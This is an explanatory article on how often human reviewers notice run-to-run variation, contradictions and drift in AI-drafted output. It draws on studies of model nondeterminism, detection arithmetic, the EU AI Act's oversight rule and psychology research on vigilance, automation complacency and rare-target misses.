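# Do people notice when AI output is unstable? The evidence on human review in deployed workflows

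## What unstable AI output is, and what reviewers are asked to catch

Many organisations that use AI to draft letters, summaries or recommendations have a reviewer, who reads each draft and accepts, edits or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer that works this way submits a file about a burst pipe to a language model and gets back a memo recommending full payment, because the pipe failed suddenly. That afternoon, a colleague who does not know this submits the same file and gets a memo recommending refusal, because the plumber's report mentions corrosion and the policy excludes gradual wear. Both memos are based on real pages of the file, and either would pass a careful reading. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing the two, and nothing in the ordinary working day gives anyone a reason to do that.

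"Unstable output" covers run-to-run variation, contradiction and drift. Run-to-run variation means different outputs from the same system on the same input, as with the two memos, which also contradict each other. A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. It can occur within a single output, as when a memo dates the leak to 3 March on its first page and to 13 March on its fourth, or across several, as when a chatbot tells one customer that a policy covers flooding and tells the next that it does not. Drift is a sudden or gradual change over time in how a system behaves on the same kind of input. The insurer's model has drifted if it referred one claim in ten to a senior adjuster in January and refers one in twenty-five by June, on much the same claims.

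Instability is different from error. A model that misreads an exclusion clause the same way every time is stable but wrong. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of how consistently models recover the structure of a prompt, states that "reproducibility is not validity." A model can also word the same sound recommendation ten different ways without doing harm. For business software, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) judges stability by the outcome of the process. On that view, the insurer can accept memos that differ in every sentence as long as the decision to pay doesn't change.

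The distinction matters for reading the evidence on reviewers because most studies measure whether people notice errors. A reviewer can be excellent at that and still be unable to catch the problem in the burst pipe example, because the sign of it is in a memo she has never seen. It is also not obvious which of the two memos is faulty.

### Where the instability comes from

Some of it is deliberate. At each step a language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token i has the score y_i, its probability is

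P(i) = e^(y_i/T) / Σ_j e^(y_j/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens and T is a setting called temperature. Take just two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the favourite comes up about 73% of the time, at 0.5 about 88%, and as T approaches zero it comes up always. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so one early draw can commit the whole text. If the memo's first sentence happens to contain the word "gradual", the rest will probably argue for refusal.

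On hosted systems, which run on the provider's machines, output often varies even when the temperature is set to zero, though that setting should prevent it. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, by tairc, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells customers that identical requests may return different outputs even at temperature zero. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let the user set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

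The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On one hardware set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on. The team ran four small open models on twelve combinations of graphics chip, chip count and batch size, always taking the top-ranked token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On a more routine mathematics set, it was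 about 1 point. Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

A customer of a hosted model does not choose the hardware or the other requests that are processed alongside their own. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers changes in server load the primary reason why the output of nearly all hosted models varies. So the insurer's second memo might differ from the first because the server was handling more requests at the time. Engineers can remove the effect on a given type of chip, but the central calculation then runs about 20% slower, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*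 (2026).

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is phrased. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models a question with a list of candidate answers and asked once for the correct ones and once for the incorrect ones. In their worked example, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000. It correctly chose C (n = 9) when asked for the correct options, but it chose C, D and E when asked for the incorrect ones. The two replies contradict each other, though neither looks unusual on its own.

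Ahn and Yin score this by comparing the answers the model called correct with the answers that remain after removing those it called incorrect. They measure the overlap with F1, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, and subtract it from 1. In the example, the first set is C and the second is A and B, so the inconsistency is total. Averaged over three collections of problems, GPT-4 scored about 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and five open models scored between 60 and 80. These models are old, and the level may well have fallen since. The finding that repetition did not expose the problem seems more durable. Over five runs the scores barely moved, and some models that varied little from run to run contradicted themselves heavily.

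Simply rewording a prompt seems to matter less for recent models, at least in the settings researchers have tried. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse published studies under instructions that were neutral, that told it to presume the claim robust, or that told it to act as a sceptical reviewer. The model's conclusion matched the original in 80%, 82% and 77% of studies, respectively. Each conclusion was a majority vote over five runs, however, which hides much of the variation that a person with a single output would see. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) scored the similarity in meaning between the models' answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1 when the prompt stayed identical and 0.96 when the wording changed, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged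 about 0.97 either way. Such averages suggest that the general meaning of an answer stays stable, but they are weaker evidence about whether a decisive "not" has been added or dropped.

The remaining causes lie with whoever runs the system. A provider may replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every request, or alter its servers without changing what the customer sees on screen. Users of Claude and of OpenAI's GPT-4o experienced such changes in 2025. Some systems also insert the current date into the hidden instructions, so two requests that look the same to the reviewer may be different inputs. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the date affects the output, and that the model returned identical text on every run when the date was held fixed.

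### How much there is to notice

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five hosted models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, the same multiple-choice questions ten times. They set the temperature to zero and fixed every other setting they could. The questions came from eight tasks, ranging from school history to accounting. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. The paper also reports a gap of up to 70%, which people sometimes confuse with the first figure. It compares two hypothetical runs: one that counts a question as right if the model ever answered it correctly, and one that counts it as wrong if the model ever answered it incorrectly.

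For a reviewer the agreement figures are more telling than the accuracy. These are GPT-4o's on four of the tasks, in the version where the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical wording in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a described path end where it began? | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Spotting a humorous edit of a band or film name | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
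| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On the band names, the answer almost always stayed the same even though the wording changed every time, so the variation was harmless. In accounting, a third of the questions got at least two different answers. Longer outputs tended to agree less, which is a concern for people who review reports rather than multiple-choice answers. The variation disappeared when the team ran one of the smaller models on its own machines, without the optimizations that providers use for speed, which is consistent with shared servers being the cause.

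All five models are out of date, and newer ones may not have the problem. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2, on a task from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Entrants had to write a single script to estimate a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 datasets they had not seen. The organisers knew the true effects because they had generated the outcomes themselves. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had entered the competition. Perrett and colleagues gave Codex the same instructions and collected 20 independent scripts.

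Three of the model's scripts did not run. Five ran but returned nonsense, with typical errors from 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations of the outcome, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranked human entries. The standard deviation of the error score was 0.029 among the human experts' entries and about 58 billion among the model's, or 709 without the two worst scripts.

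The study's main comparison is imperfect because the model's spread comes from repeated attempts by one model, while the human spread comes from different teams rather than one statistician repeating the job. The teams had also chosen to compete, and presumably checked their work before submitting it. Of the model's twenty scripts, three crashed and five gave useless results. These counts are bad, and a better guide than the standard deviation, which is in the billions mostly because of a handful of extreme errors. A crash is obvious without a reviewer, but the other five scripts failed through what the paper calls subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the sample wrongly, which a reviewer would have had to find in the code. The study had no reviewers, so it can't show whether one would have found them.

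In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, analyse how often a Canadian province reappoints people to public posts. They ran each configuration ten times, for 480 runs in all. The output was nearly always well formed, with the right columns and plausible values, but the estimates fell into separate clusters because the models made different unannounced choices about which records to drop or how to break ties. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few would have led a reader to report one. Results could differ even at temperature zero. The study covered one task on one dataset, and its instructions left room for interpretation, much as a manager's would.

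Other tests of recent models find much less variation in total scores, but individual answers can still change between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), total scores never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points across five runs of a full set of exam questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated a large set of school mathematics problems, always choosing the top-ranked token, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes flipped. The flips went about equally in each direction, so the average stayed the same. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether a model can find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. (An agent is a model that acts over many steps and may take a different course on each run.) Two runs of Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.452 but named different steps in 9 of the 126 cases. An evaluator comparing scores would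 call that stable, but a reviewer handles cases one at a time and can't rely on a stable average.

How much output varies between runs depends heavily on the model and the task. On clinical questions in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), three identical runs of Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1, 43.4 and 43.2 on one measure. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one group in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in every run.

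Variation was also hard to tell from drift in the engineering study. Claude Opus 5 scored 23, 26 and 29 on a set of 30 flawed problems, then 12 in a new collection begun about a day after the first. The provider may have changed something, or three runs may have been too few to show how widely the model's scores vary. The data cannot show which. The researchers had a fixed test and a record of earlier scores, which is more than most reviewers have.

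### What the reviewer is there to do

Organisations arrange review in a few common ways. A person may read every output before release, or only a sample, say one memo in twenty, usually to judge the system as a whole. Alternatively, software may release most outputs without review and send a person only the exceptions, such as large claims or cases where the model's reported confidence is low. All of these arrangements could miss the burst pipe case. If the insurer reviews everything, a different handler may approve each memo. A sample is unlikely to contain both memos, and neither looks like an exception.

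A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that she flags or corrects, and her false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she flags as faulty. If 20 of 200 memos are faulty, and she flags 12 of those and 9 of the 180 sound ones, her catch rate is 60% and her false alarm rate is 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every fault. To compute these rates, an experimenter has to know which outputs are faulty, and usually does this by using planted errors, which are faults added to the work on purpose. The corresponding tool for drift is a reference set, a fixed set of inputs that someone runs repeatedly to compare the outputs over time.

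Psychologists name two ways reviewers go wrong. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it usually works, as when the handler stops opening the plumber's report after three hundred sound memos. Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it, as when she reads in the report that the pipe burst without warning but signs the refusal anyway because the memo recommends it. Reminding her to open the file might help with complacency, but it would not help with bias.

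European law now mentions automation bias by name, in the AI Act's human oversight rule for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines what it means to write a psychological concept into a statute, and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between the companies that provide AI systems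 and the organisations that deploy them.

Unstable output surely counts as unexpected performance, but the article does not set a rate at which the overseer must catch it. It also does not require that the overseer see a second output for the same input or a record of the system's past behavior.

The duty also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Most systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

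## How much instability a reviewer could notice: the arithmetic

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much instability a reviewer would miss even if they read every word and never tired. The inputs are assumptions, mostly chosen because they are round numbers, but published measurements give some sense of whether they are about the right size.

### Two answers to the same file

Suppose a system has to choose between two answers, pay or refuse. Assume that on a particular file it gives the less common answer with probability q, and that each run is independent of the others. One run can't show any disagreement. With k runs, the reviewer sees only agreement if every run gives the common answer, which has probability (1−q)^k, or if every run gives the rare one, which has probability q^k. The chance that she sees both answers is therefore

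1 − (1−q)^k − q^k

If q is 0.1, the chance of seeing different outputs is 18% with two runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. A reviewer who ran the file ten times would still have about a one in three chance of concluding that the system was stable.

A q of 0.1 looks high for short yes-or-no dilemmas. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 of them to five models, three times each, at temperature zero. All three answers matched in 85% of cases for DeepSeek-R1, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Llama model never changed an answer, although Claude refused one case. If q were the same for every case, it would be about 0.05 for DeepSeek and about 0.02 for GPT-5.

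AI answers seem less stable on harder questions. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six AI systems five times each about four hospital decisions, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Half of the 24 combinations of system and case produced both answers, and the minority answer made up 15% of all runs. The team had picked decisions on which doctors differ, and the models date from spring 2025. Reported consistency varies even more in cancer care. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent across repeated queries, and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were.

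The bigger problem with the calculation is that q varies from file to file. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a model called Jev five times on the same grading task, in which Jev estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On one set of answers, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in all of those Jev's average probability was between 40% and 60%. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, likewise attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items where a model's top two options are nearly tied.

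That changes what repetition can achieve. Assume that one file in five is a coin toss and the other four are perfectly stable. The average q is still 0.1, but the chance of seeing both answers on a randomly chosen file is now much lower:

| Assumed q | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on every file | 0% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1 on every file | 0% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
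| 0.4 on every file | 0% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 on one file in five, 0 on the rest | 0% | 10% | 19% | 20% |

In the last row, five runs are enough to detect nearly all the instability. But the first column describes most review, and it is zero for every value of q.

The assumption that runs are independent can also be wrong. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of 14 models on the same questions and found that 221 of 4,116 results flipped, ranging from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. As with the engineering problems described earlier, the data can't separate unstable answers to individual questions from a temporary service problem during one run. Some systems also store replies and return them when a request is repeated, so a reviewer who reruns a file may get a stored copy of the first memo and take it as confirmation.

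### Ten reviewers

In an office, two memos on the same facts meet only by chance. Assume that two identical files arrive, that each goes at random to one of ten reviewers, and that q is 0.1. The two memos conflict 18% of the time, and one reviewer gets both files 10% of the time. Assume also that a reviewer who gets both notices a conflict half the time, since weeks may separate the two. She then notices one in

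0.18 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9%

of such pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, 180 conflict, 18 of those conflicts land on a single desk, and reviewers notice 9. The insurer acts on the other 171 without anyone knowing.

Most of the loss comes from dividing the work among reviewers. If every reviewer had a perfect memory, the figure would only rise to 1.8%, whereas sending repeat files to the same person would raise it to 9%. A less stable system wouldn't raise the figure much either, because two runs can disagree at most half the time. With ten reviewers and no change in memory, the figure can't exceed 2.5%. The same arithmetic applies when people write the memos, which is why some organisations run noise audits, where several people judge the same case and someone compares the results.

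Identical files are also rare. A reviewer who sees a payment in one file and a refusal in a similar one can attribute the two outcomes to differences between the files rather than to unstable output.

### What one memo can reveal

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how well she can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and also on how much suspicion she needs before she flags something. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates the two. It measures the first with

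d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, with an assumed catch rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 5%. Her d′ is 0.253 − (−1.645), or about 1.90. In the standard version of the theory, the same reviewer could catch 85% by accepting a false alarm rate of 20%, or could cut her false alarms to 1% and catch only 33%. Her d′ would be 1.90 each time. A d′ of zero means that she flags faulty and sound outputs equally often, and so can't tell them apart at all.

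*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people overseeing AI, who try to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) extends it to monitoring in general and lists the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as one precondition.

Reviewers may have no cue to run-to-run variation. Suppose that two files produce equally well-argued memos, but the system would always repeat the first and would reverse the second on half its runs. A reviewer who sees one memo per file can't tell which is unstable. She might flag 5% of stable memos and 5% of unstable ones, which gives a d′ of zero for instability even if her d′ for errors is excellent. She could notice a contradiction within a single memo, because both statements are on the page.

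A reviewer might still be able to detect instability from an answer's wording. In the hospital study, the systems that advised against an immediate transfusion tended to write at length and hedge, and Grok 3, which wrote by far the longest answers, was also the least consistent. But Landon and colleagues also report that no system explicitly pointed out how uncertain the decisions were. A stated confidence score may not help either. Mitsuyama and colleagues had each model rate its own certainty, and the model with the highest median, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.95, changed its answer on 6 of 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest median, 0.75, and never changed its answer. A reviewer who chose the most confident model expecting consistent answers would have chosen the wrong one, although confidence could still help show which of a single model's answers are likely to change.

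### Counting errors to detect drift

Drift leaves traces that one person can in principle see, provided that she counts. Assume that a system's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. In 100 memos that means two more faulty ones, which is easily chance. The usual way to decide how many cases are enough is a sample-size formula for comparing two proportions, which Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give for clinical studies:

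n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of cases needed in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and p̄ is their average. The constants rest on two further assumptions, both conventional. The test has a 5% chance of falsely indicating a rise or fall when the error rate hasn't changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a change when the rate has doubled.

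With error rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140 cases before the change and as many after it, assuming reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the recorded rates are 1% and 2%, and n rises to about 2,320. Halving the gap between the rates would by itself quadruple n, but rarer events also vary less in absolute terms, so n only about doubles.

A reviewer who reads 20 memos a day, another assumption, would need 116 working days in each period to collect 2,320. Ten reviewers who pooled their records would need about 12. Without pooling, each reviewer has to rely on impressions, which can easily be wrong. If she reads 200 memos a month and catches half the errors, she finds an average of two a month before the error rate doubles and four after. Counts this small vary so much by chance that in roughly a quarter of comparisons, she will catch no more errors in the month after the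 doubling than in the month before.

False alarms make an increase in errors much harder to detect if nobody checks which flags were justified. If reviewers catch half the errors and also flag 5% of sound memos, the share of memos flagged goes from 5.9% to 6.8% when the error rate rises, and detecting that change takes about 11,500 cases per period. A log of confirmed errors is therefore much more useful than a log of all flags.

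Some drift is easier to detect by counting. The insurer's referrals fell from one claim in ten to one in twenty-five, and by the same formula, only about 280 claims per period are needed to detect that change. The referral is written on the memo, so nobody has to recognise an error. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study for AI that reads medical scans, takes this approach but keeps a running total instead of comparing two fixed periods. Each new scan adds evidence for or against a doubling of the odds that the AI reports a finding, after adjusting for details such as the patient's age and sex.

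The adjustment matters because the formula assumes that the cases stay the same. A storm could change an insurer's claims overnight without any change in the model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the women attending varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect, especially as few of them had cancer. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that larger samples made its tests more sensitive, but it warns that small institutions may have to choose between checking often and checking sensitively. An office that waits for 2,320 memos before checking will already have released them all.

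### A worse system or a less careful reviewer

All of these sample sizes assume that the catch rate holds still. What a log records is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate. Assume that errors double from 2% to 4% while the catch rate falls from 50% to 25%:

- Before: 0.02 × 0.50 = 1% of memos have a recorded error.
- After: 0.04 × 0.25 = 1% of memos have a recorded error.

Reviewers still log 10 corrections per 1,000 memos, but they now miss 30 errors instead of 10, so three times as many reach customers. A manager looking at the log would think the system was steady and the reviewers dependable.

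More data won't solve this. A hundred thousand memos would establish very precisely that the recorded error rate is 1%, but that rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors reviewers catch, and many pairs of values give the same product. The log can also mislead in the other direction. If the system's error rate stays at 2% and reviewers go from catching half the errors to catching all of them, recorded errors double, and the office may conclude that the model got worse when only the reviewing changed.

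The catch rate may have fallen because reviewers became worse at telling faulty memos from sound ones, or only because they became more reluctant to flag. Signal detection theory separates the two with d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell the memos apart. Suppose they at first caught half the faulty memos and flagged 5% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.64. If they now catch 25% and still flag 5% of sound memos, d′ has dropped to 0.97, which fits the first explanation. If they catch 25% but flag only 1% of sound memos, d′ is unchanged, which fits the second. An office that checks its flags can see false alarms fall and should treat this as a warning even when the count of real errors looks steady, though these checks don't show how many errors reviewers missed.

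An office that reviews AI memos could plant errors to estimate how many its reviewers miss. It could also have an expert reread a sample of memos, but the choice of sample matters. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* examines a similar problem in AI that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage, where mistakes in the human labels distort the AI's measured performance. It recommends rechecking about 5% of the images on which the AI and the human label disagree. Rechecking only disagreements in the office would miss the errors that matter most here, because a reviewer who approves a faulty memo agrees with the AI. The expert would have to reread a sample of approved memos as well.

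### What the calculations leave out

Unlike the reviewers in these calculations, real reviewers remember earlier cases. A handler who has seen the model refuse a dozen corrosion claims may question one it recommends paying, even though no two files were identical. A single memo then gives her some evidence of instability, because she can compare it with those she remembers, and her d′ is above zero. How far above depends on how well people remember, which we can't work out by arithmetic.

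The drift formula also counts all errors alike, although some are conspicuous. Suppose an update makes the model address 1% of its memos to the wrong customer, a mistake it never made before and that any reviewer would recognise. Someone who reads 20 memos a day will read 200 in two working weeks, which gives her an 87% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, and one may be enough for her to report it. It would take her months to detect a rise in subtle misreadings of an exclusion clause.

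The calculation with ten reviewers assumed that conflicts between memos handled by different reviewers never come to light, but colleagues talk. If conversation exposes one in ten of those conflicts, the share of identical pairs in which someone notices a conflict rises from 0.9% to 2.5%. If it exposes three in ten, the share rises to 5.8%. Because nine out of ten pairs are split between reviewers, even a little discussion raises the share more than a perfect memory would.

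## Older experiments on monitoring machines and reading contradictory text

The share of faults a reviewer catches depends on how long she has been working, how often faults appear and what else she has to do. Psychologists measured these effects decades before anyone reviewed AI text, in experiments where people watched dials, searched pictures or read short essays. Most tested whether people noticed a fault or a target. The experiments with contradictory essays tested a form of instability directly, and one small study of automation came close to testing drift.

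### The decline over a watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew searching for submarines by radar missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they watched, despite being well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, the decline was usually over within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

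In many of the studies, people remained as good at telling signals from background, as measured by d′, but became less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how few there were. Their false alarms fell along with their catches. A drop in catches after half an hour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become worse at recognizing mistakes. Discrimination seems to decline only under harsher conditions, such as faint signals, a fast stream of events or a task that relies on memory.

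A long shift seems most likely to damage a reviewer's judgement when they need to notice that a memo contradicts one from the morning, because this depends on memory, whereas checking a memo against the file requires little.

The comparison with dial-watching is limited because a double jump lasts only a moment, whereas a memo stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tasks and X-ray screening. The reviewer also sets her own pace, unless she has a quota. In vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, so a quota would make her task more like that of Mackworth's participants.

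The evidence on complicated tasks conflicts. In one experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours, and their performance hardly declined, but they missed signals throughout. If reading memos is like watching these larger numbers of sources, an office that compares its reviewers' first and last hours will see little difference and could wrongly conclude that they are catching nearly everything.

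### An aid that fails at a steady rate

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied 24 adults who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had a machine to help them. In a computer flight simulation, they steered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four gauges whose pointers sometimes moved out of position. Software detected and corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. All the participants knew that the software was not completely reliable.

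Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. For one group of participants, the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 faults in every block for some of them and 9 in every block for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Both groups began by catching about the same share of the faults the software missed. From the second block on, the group with alternating software caught significantly more of these faults, and after the fourth block it was catching over 80% of them. The rate for the group with constant software stayed low.

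The reliability of the constant software made no significant difference. This is surprising, because people usually detect frequent signals more easily, and the less reliable version left seven faults per block for the participant to catch, compared with two for the more reliable version. But the experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions, so it could have detected only a large difference.

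The team explains this using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it. An operator can make up her mind about software that behaves the same way in every block, but has less reason to if the software keeps changing. The experiment recorded key presses rather than opinions, so this explanation is an interpretation.

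The participants' workload also mattered. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two such experiments with 40 people in all. When the gauges were their only task, participants caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Someone who also has to steer must decide how often to look at the gauges, and a steady record is a reason to look less often. One result from 1992 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the people with constant software steered and managed fuel no better than the others. Any attention they moved away from the gauges did not visibly help them elsewhere.

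Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Moray and Inagaki had argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures alone don't prove complacency, because an operator who checks a reliable gauge as often as she should will still miss some faults. A researcher would have to show that she checked it less often than the best strategy requires.

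An insurer whose model produces 98 sound memos in every 100, month after month, is in effect giving its handlers software of constant reliability. If they review memos between phone calls, they also have competing tasks, and the single-task result suggests that protected time for review might help. That time would make a handler more likely to read a memo properly, but she may still not notice that it misreads an exclusion clause. A pointer out of position is easier to detect, because anyone who looks at it can see that something is wrong.

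The people whose software alternated between more and less reliable caught more individual faults, but this isn't evidence that reviewers notice drift, because they may not have realised that the reliability was changing.

### Faults that hardly ever occur

A reliable system also makes faults rare, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping photographs. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

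Training does not remove the effect. In the study reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, since no patient's care depended on the later session. One of the researchers, writing in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained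 airport screeners also miss rare targets.

How often people miss a fault seems to depend on how rare that particular kind of fault is. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches of simulated luggage in a smartphone game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An insurer's overall error rate could therefore be misleading. If 4% of its memos contain a mistake but only one in a thousand contradicts itself, reviewers may be good at catching the common mistakes but still miss many of the contradictions.

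Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Searchers might give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, in which case an office could help by making them look for longer. Or they might look straight at the target but demand more evidence before reporting it, in which case extra time would help less. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found signs of both. When targets were rarer, people answered "absent" faster and were less willing to report a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, did not vary with rarity.

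Eye-tracking evidence at first suggested that people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching too early. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite a study in which 10% of displays held a target and searchers had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed. Becker and colleagues then removed the opportunity to stop early. In their first experiment, 80 people watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, with no "absent" response that would end the search. Another 113 people searched still displays. If early stopping were the main cause, the low prevalence effect should have been smaller for the moving letters, but it was about the same size.

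In their second experiment, people searched for two targets at once, one of which appeared 40% of the time and the other 10%. They missed the rarer target more often, although stopping early should have made them miss both equally. Similarly, a handler who often corrects a memo's tone but rarely finds a contradiction may keep noticing problems with tone while missing contradictions on the same page, even if she reads to the end.

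Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose mind wandering as another cause of misses. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, and after one in four searches they said whether they had been thinking about the task. People whose targets were rare reported more mind wandering on the displays that held a target. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, rarity itself did little more to predict misses.

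Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, and one reason for caution is that mind wandering made "absent" answers slower in their results, whereas rare targets make them faster. The measure also relies on people's own reports of their thoughts after the search. The team withheld feedback so that people would not connect their lapses with their mistakes, but someone who suspects she has just missed a target may still be more willing to say her mind had wandered.

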